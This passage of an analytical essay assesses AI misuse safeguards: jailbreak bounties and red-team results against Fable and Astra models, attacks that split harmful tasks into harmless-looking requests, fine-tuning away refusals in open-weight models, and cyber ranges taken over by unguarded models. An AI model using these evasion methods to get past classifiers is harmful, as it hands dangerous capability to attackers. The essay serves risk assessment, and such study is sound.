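| Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | 6,500 requests, 74 hours | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks |
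| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's automated attacker | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

Other outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks for Fable 5, but a criminal who made the same attempts as these testers would nearly always have failed.

Anthropic also runs its own automated attack. An AI model without safeguards plays the attacker and gets 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as encrypting a victim's files. By this measure, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

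The attacker sometimes reached its goal. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack ran on the fallback model, which takes over when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1. On most interfaces, the fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8. So the classifiers kept attackers away from the strongest model, as they did in some of the biological cases, but they didn't prevent the harmful task. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. That is reassuring about the release of Fable 5.1, but it doesn't show how much harm people can do with Opus 4.8.

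This protection also hindered honest users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic had also acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a newly added classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

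Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos for the 5.2 versions and expanded its verification programmes for organisations that need fewer restrictions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

People disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Part of the disagreement was over whether getting past the model's own refusals counts as a jailbreak if the separate classifiers still work. For assessing risk, the important question is whether the attacker got dangerous help that was hard to find elsewhere. By that standard, Anthropic's reply is fair if its account of the outputs is accurate, but the company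 was judging its own product.

### What OpenAI measured on Astra

The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured how often the model itself refused, with the classifiers and other safeguards OpenAI uses in production switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise these attackers, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. A refusal rate of 91.5% would be poor for a complete system, since eight independent tries would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. But an attacker who gets past the model still has to get past the classifiers.

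OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns. It counted Astra as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This measures resistance to a determined attacker much better than an average refusal rate does, and Astra scored better on it than earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so the extra robustness did not come simply from refusing more.

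In Anthropic's tests of the equivalent layer, by contrast, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Fable 5. Without the production classifiers, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests in seven languages, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. Most of the shortfall against Anthropic's other recent models came from questions about illegal drugs, where it often refused the request itself but then gave related practical details. With the standard instructions Anthropic adds on Claude.ai, the figure rose to 99.53%. The model wrongly refused none of the harmless requests without those instructions and 0.34% with them. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic used ordinary harmful requests and OpenAI used jailbreaks.

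### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology

Much of the most dangerous knowledge in biology is fairly narrow, such as how to make and spread a known pathogen, and few people ever need it. A developer can therefore block somewhat more than this knowledge and, after tuning the classifier, still allow most biology questions. Deciding what to block is harder in professional research, as the orthopoxvirus grant application showed, but a classifier meant to stop novices doesn't have to resolve every such case.

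Cybersecurity has no comparable core, because attackers and hired testers ask for the same things and only their authorisation differs. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright, including those for ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, because they help attackers far more than defenders. For much of the rest, it has to rely on rough indicators.

One indicator is the form of the software. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, which is how companies usually distribute software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often don't. The rule also blocks some honest users, such as a company that wants to check a program it has bought.

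Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but allows it to find the rest so that defenders can fix them. If other models catch up, Fable 5's classifiers will have less to block, even if they never make a mistake.

If a false refusal keeps a defender from getting help with a flaw, the flaw may stay open for an attacker to find by other means. A very strict classifier could therefore, in theory, make the public less safe, which is a reason to combine classifiers with trusted access. OpenAI similarly uses what it knows about an account. It has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

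Success is easier to measure in cybersecurity, however, because software can check whether an exploit works. In the weapons experiments, a language model compared each answer with a marking scheme, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory, so some of the answers counted as successful may have been useless.

None of this evidence carries over to fraud. Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude scams that don't involve malware, such as a fake dating app, so strong results against hackers are no reason to expect the same against these scams, though other classifiers may catch some of them. For influence operations, Anthropic tests the model's own behaviour with simulated users who gradually reveal a deceptive purpose. Mythos 5.1 helped with the ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but declined to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts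 look like independent people.

### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

In the Fable 5.1 tests, testers from Trajectory Labs had to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. They reported 11 candidate breaks of the safeguards across four tasks, and Anthropic judged one to be permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, without showing Fable the target or the purpose. The safeguards blocked them when they stated the purpose.

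Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, weaker model and a lot of manual work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, though the tests did not measure this. If Anthropic is right, these breaks gave the testers little uplift.

Better training can't fully solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about how a type of software flaw works, and one of them is preparing an attack. A classifier that is given only the question has no basis for treating the attacker differently, so it must either let the attacker through or refuse the 999 honest people too. The same is true of every other part of an attack that honest people also ask about.

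A provider can do better only by using more information than the single exchange contains. It can look at earlier conversations, which is why data retention matters, or at who the customer is. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are better at considering several conversations together. An attacker can respond by spreading the parts across several accounts or companies, so no single provider has the information it needs.

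Splitting a task also has drawbacks for the attacker. Dividing a job into innocent parts and putting the results together requires an understanding of the job that a novice lacks. The Trajectory testers were professionals. The attacker also gives up much of what makes an AI agent dangerous, its ability to carry out a long task by itself. Splitting therefore weakens classifiers most against skilled people, who need the least help.

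This protection will probably shrink. A second model can already do some of the assembly, and attackers will need less skill if freely available models become good enough to plan the whole job and divide it up. The parts also become more useful as the guarded model improves. Withholding the stronger model would deny those parts to attackers, but also to everyone who asks for them for legitimate reasons.

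### Paid testers and patient attackers

A failed search for jailbreaks puts an upper limit on how often attackers can find them. Assuming attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours, as in Cunningham and colleagues' final test, means with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about one per 580 hours. It may be far lower, but the test doesn't rule out that one person working full-time would succeed in about 15 weeks, or a team of five in three. For the 1,000-hour public bounty on Fable 5, the limit is about one per 330 hours.

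This protects well against a fraudster or a bored student, but much less well against a state agency that can employ a team for a year. The calculation also gives every hour equal weight. Several hundred part-timers who spend a thousand hours in total, many of them trying the same obvious ideas, may explore less than one specialist who spends a thousand hours and learns from each failure. The specialists outside Anthropic's bounty succeeded after the paid participants had failed.

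A patient attacker has other advantages. Bounty hunters are paid to report the jailbreaks they find, and the developer then fixes the flaws. A spy or a criminal can keep a jailbreak secret until it is most valuable, or wait for a new model or an update to introduce a flaw that wasn't there during the test. A reward of $15,000 is unlikely to attract anyone who could earn more by using or selling the jailbreak.

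In other respects, tests are harder on the safeguards than real attacks. Testers know which questions they need answered, and often learn at once whether they have succeeded. Anthropic's automated attacker could make 400 calls without losing its account, whereas a real user who did the same would risk a ban. Real attackers may also be unable to check whether a dangerous answer is correct. This would be especially hard for a novice in biology, who would probably need longer than an expert to break a classifier.

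Patient attackers also matter when interpreting Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks adds up scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique scores zero on the last measure if finding it takes months of specialist work. That makes sense for prioritizing repairs, because few people could find such a technique. But a hostile intelligence service that had spent those months would have a jailbreak with a reduced score, and would have no reason to report it.

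## Open-weight models, which need no account

An attacker who doesn't want to spend months on a jailbreak can download an open-weight model instead. There is no account to ban, no customer to identify and no provider reading the requests. The developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but users can leave it out. After release, the developer can't repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as persistent and irreversible.

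Bans protect a hosted model mainly by making retries slow. After a failed attempt with a downloaded model, the user can try again and pay only for computing time, which is cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which gets less far.

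Hardware is the main remaining obstacle. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it needs about ten times the memory of the best home graphics cards, but a single rented server with eight data-centre chips can hold it. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, a result it lists in *Open-weight models*. Hardware may therefore delay amateurs by up to a year, and funded groups hardly at all.

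### Safeguards that travel with the weights

The effects of refusal training remain in a downloaded model because they are stored in its parameters. But anyone who has the parameters can train them further, and AISI notes that this often reverses refusal training easily.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI measured how much an attacker could gain this way. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could by training it on tasks related to biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking contests. It still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level. In biology it was at best slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's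 decision to release gpt-oss.

The model's refusals had failed, so the release passed this test because the model was weak. A stronger model might not pass. Comparing new releases with existing open-weight models is also flawed, because if every developer may go slightly beyond the last release, many small steps can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of this training, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

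Tamper-resistant training aims at the same result later in the process. The developer adjusts a finished model so that further training fails to bring out the dangerous ability, for example by simulating such attacks and correcting the model whenever they work. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering resisted such attacks more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after the main training, which is a reason to start earlier.

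However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects most against novices who don't know what to look for, and less against a trained biologist who has the relevant papers. The models were also very small by 2026 standards. GLM-5.3 is about 46 times as large, and a model of that size may be able to infer some of the missing facts from related, ordinary science.

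Like classifiers, filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. Attacking software mostly requires understanding it, and no developer will leave that understanding out of a model meant for programmers.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot, another Chinese company, measured its model's ability to write working exploits and lowered it before releasing the weights. The change may not last. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still a strong programming model, so restoring the lost ability is probably much easier than teaching biology to a model that has never seen any.

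### Tests before release, and control of computing power

Testing helps only if a bad result can stop the release. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments. After two weeks of tests, it published the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring apply only when people use the model through a host that runs them.

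The refusals built into GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu. But the safety organisation SaferAI had already found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

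Zhipu argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools. Open weights have a real benefit here, because an independent researcher who can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier can use GLM-5.3 without asking anyone for permission.

Governments can also try to control the computing power that developers need to train dangerous models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share was still enough for its developers to produce GLM-5.3.

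It would also be hard to decide which stage of training to limit. Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour and skills. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". A rule that applied only to the initial training of new base models would not have covered the post-training that made GLM-5.3 dangerous.

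### How long the capability lag is

Researchers measure the lag in months by finding the date when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. The result depends on the test and on the date they count back from.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

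The lag seems longer in hacking. Epoch AI combines several tests into a Cyber ECI, a version of its general capabilities index. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this scale, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months, counting back from October, but it is roughly four to six months if counted from the end of August, when the weights came out. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

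AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI treats the results on them as weaker evidence because it has only a few.

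Claims made at launch tend to be more favourable than the results of independent tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at acting as an agent. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 weaker than Opus 4.8 at hacking, but thought it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

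Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working exploits. Public tests can make open models' lag look smaller than it is, because developers can tune their models to them, on purpose or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on private ones but only four to six on public ones.

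The evidence for biology is more limited. The Next Web reports SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks. A score on such tasks is weak evidence of whether the model would help a novice complete months of laboratory work.

The table adds Epoch AI's general average and an estimate by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported.

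| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, counted from October 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
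| The Next Web | Hacking and biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test. Closed laboratories may have privately had models with the same abilities earlier, so the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable one is probably longer than these figures show. But a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use doesn't help attackers.

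### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The clearest example of a spreading ability is the ability to build complete, sophisticated exploits autonomously. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to do this.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected partners only | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that block exploit development | 63 |
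| Mid-June | Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, which matches closed models from February on short hacking tasks | About 70 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3, for selected partners only | 129 |
| End of August | Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |
| 29 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 can attack recent versions of Firefox | 205 |

The ability went from about 40 companies to anyone with a suitable server in under five months. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index (160 to 165), but Fasano and colleagues consider the two comparable in building exploits. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees, though he is much less worried about the consequences. He wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

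Anthropic's partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But users aren't protected until a fix reaches them, and the fix itself can reveal the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this "patch gap" by giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who opened a web page prepared for the attack could have lost files and saved passwords.

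The many fixes that Mythos prompted may therefore have given attackers more material, at least where software makers publish a fix well before they ship it to users. Companies can shorten this delay by shipping sooner, which is less burdensome than any restriction on models. Lambert points out that a browser exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit the malicious page.

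### Misuse of open-weight models so far

Few public cases clearly involve an open-weight model. One is the Chinese influence operation that OpenAI learned about from a user's status reports. The operation ran models on its own computers. The surveillance system in Mali also runs on a local model. In August 2026, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model, because an open-source agent is the software around a model and can send its requests to a hosted one.

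Lambert takes the short list as a good sign. More than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that even if Mythos had become freely available in April, it would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused a sudden jump in risk. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. These events don't settle the matter, because it isn't possible to tell from a disclosed flaw which model, if any, helped to find it.

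The list of known cases would also be short if misuse were common but hard to see. Anthropic and OpenAI can publish cases because they can read their users' requests. Outsiders can't read the requests sent to a private server, and an investigator who later finds malware often can't tell what wrote it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects private models to matter most to criminal and quasi-state groups, whose members could each manage a team of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

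Nobody knows what share of attackers still choose closed models, but many clearly do. They steal API keys, pay resellers and open dozens of accounts, although they could download an open-weight model, which needs no account. Two likely reasons are that closed models are more capable and that attackers don't have to run a server to use them. Their effort suggests that losing access to a hosted model still hinders them. But most of the published cases predate GLM-5.3, which came out at the end of August, so they don't show that this will last.

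### Whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities

If open-weight developers depend on copying closed models, slowing the development of closed models would slow open ones too. Anthropic's accounts of distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies copied on a very large scale, but not how much the copying contributed to the companies' own models.

GLM-5.3 may have gained some of its hacking ability from American models. Zhipu announced it only weeks after trying to extract hacking abilities from those models, and all the improvement came from post-training, the stage where a developer would use another model's transcripts. But post-training is also where a model practises on tasks and learns from the results, and this suits hacking because software can check whether an exploit works. Zhipu's account of its method fits either explanation.

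The White House claimed in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on select benchmarks. A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills. The longer lag on private benchmarks gives the White House's claim some support. But a model that starts by imitating a stronger one can then improve through practice, so it need not remain weaker.

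This path is harder in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. A student model would have to rely more on its teacher's answers, and the teacher's classifiers block the most dangerous ones. Distillation therefore probably passes on hacking skills more easily than the knowledge needed for a biological weapon, although the student will also pick up general reasoning that helps with both.

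In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported that November. Their defense addressed whether the practice is legitimate, but not how much China gains from it, and Reuters's sources disagreed about the gains. An American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

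Anthropic observed no distillation of Mythos Preview, yet an open-weight model came close to matching it within five months. Zhipu evidently didn't need transcripts from Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability, unless it obtained some unnoticed. It may still have needed the transcripts it took from Claude Opus 4.6 and its American rival. If Amazon trained Ergo without distillation, a developer can get within six months of the frontier unaided, and distillation might account for the Chinese lead of about three months. But Amazon and Moonshot differ in so many other ways that this is little more than a guess.

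### What a halt would do to open-weight models

Because open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months, bans and classifiers on a closed model mostly postpone the misuse of any particular ability. They still hinder people who can't run a large open-weight model, and they still limit misuse of the newest abilities in each new generation. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. This goes too far, given what defenders did with the five months they had, but Uren is right that such a restriction can't last long.

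The same lag weakens the case for a halt, depending on how much distillation contributes to open-weight progress. If open-weight models trail by six months and closed models would gain a dangerous new ability a year from now, then without a halt the ability becomes freely available in 18 months. If every closed developer stops today, open-weight developers catch up in six months, their usual speed, because they can still copy existing models. They then have 12 months' worth of progress left to make with nothing better to copy.

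| Part of open-weight developers' speed that comes from copying (invented figures) | Time until the ability is freely available |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| A quarter | 22 months |
| Half | 30 months |
| Three quarters | 54 months |
| All | Never |

In the first row, the halt gains no time and does some harm, because attackers and defenders get the ability on the same day. Without the halt, closed developers would have had the ability for six months before it became freely available and could have given it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In the lower rows, the halt gains years in which society could adapt.

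A halt by one developer wouldn't achieve this even if distillation mattered a great deal, because open-weight developers would distill another developer's models instead. Zhipu partly did so after Fable's safeguards spoiled its results.

Keeping a finished model off the market prevents others from training copies on its answers, as a training pause would, but only the pause also stops the laboratory's own progress. If this copying, known as distillation, is the main concern, developers could sell their strongest models to far fewer customers and continue their research, though many honest users would lose access.

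Open-weight developers could also withhold their weights while offering the model through an API. This would let them use account bans and classifiers, and would sacrifice much less than a pause in training. Zhipu waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 11 days after announcing the model. A longer wait would give up some of the benefits of openness, and every developer near the frontier would have to take part, since anyone could use a single set of published weights.

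## Uplift trials and figures on harm

If someone gets past a ban, an identity check or a classifier, how much that matters depends on what the model then does for them. Researchers can measure this before anyone comes to harm by giving a model to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups achieve. They can also look for actual harm in records of break-ins and fraud.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

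Most early public trials in biology tested planning on paper, and the few that put people in a laboratory were small, short or both. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

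Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Staff told them the goals but not the methods. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

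Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three procedures (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish.

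Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced a novice's chance of success or more than doubled it.

Because the models had no classifiers, the estimate also gives an upper bound on the share of successes that classifiers could have prevented. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, about 30% of the successes in the AI group were due to AI, and even a perfect classifier could have prevented only those. The other 70% would have happened with a search engine. At the top of the interval, the preventable share is about 62%.

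The trial's headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to complete the main test. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

Some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The users probably contributed too, as 40% of them never uploaded a photo to the model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

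A real attacker would be worse off than these participants in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks of half-days and get better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who were the people using Claude in Anthropic's five published cases.

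The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that would benefit from a reassuring result, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and used blinded assessors, which left little room for those companies' interests to affect the main result.

### How quickly the result ages

The paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first laboratory session. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the study, so most of the work relied on models that were already old by publication.

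Hacking gives some idea of how much can change in the 15 months after the biology trial ended. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat the projections. Over 15 months, the length would grow about ninefold if it doubled every 4.7 months, and less than fourfold if it doubled every eight.

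Laboratory help may not improve at that rate, since a better model doesn't improve a novice's manual skill. But better models can avoid mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences, and users are gaining experience too. The finding of a modest benefit therefore applies to models from mid-2025. A developer that relied on it in a safety case for a late-2026 model would be assuming that the benefit is still modest, which is what the safety case needs to show.

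A developer that wanted to run an equivalent trial before releasing a new model would have to delay the release by at least two months, the time participants spend in the laboratory. That delay would be a real burden, though a small one compared with an open-ended halt.

### What an unguarded Astra can do to a network

In cybersecurity, testers can measure what a model does by itself. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to take them over. AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these ranges, *The Last Ones*, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network is small and weakly defended, with a route deliberately included for attackers.

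The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Nobody deliberately built in a way to break in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

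| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

These results do not mean that Astra can take over any defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The test therefore couldn't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done lasting damage. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively had a foothold inside the company, which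 a real attacker would first have to gain.

The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more than the range required.

Real products are less uniformly vulnerable. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top class, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% in each of the first three classes.

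AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker could gain if those safeguards failed completely. Jailbreaks seldom defeat safeguards that thoroughly. The attacker has to keep getting past the classifiers for the whole run, typically 15 hours, which gives OpenAI many exchanges to inspect. The fastest successful run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes, but a ban within the first few hours would still have interrupted every successful run.

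The price would deter few attackers. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts on networks like this one, and a single ransom can be worth many times that. An attacker who found a reliable jailbreak could also use it to attack one company after another until OpenAI noticed. The number of successful jailbreaks would therefore understate the damage, because each may lead to many break-ins.

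The safeguards also become less effective as open-weight models improve. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months in hacking, a comparable one will arrive between January and April 2027. The lag may be longer on a range like Zero Energy than on the shorter tests behind that estimate, but nobody has yet published a result for an open-weight model on Zero Energy.

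### Break-ins outside the laboratory

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, according to TeckNexus' *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw. This method overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Verizon also says that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months.

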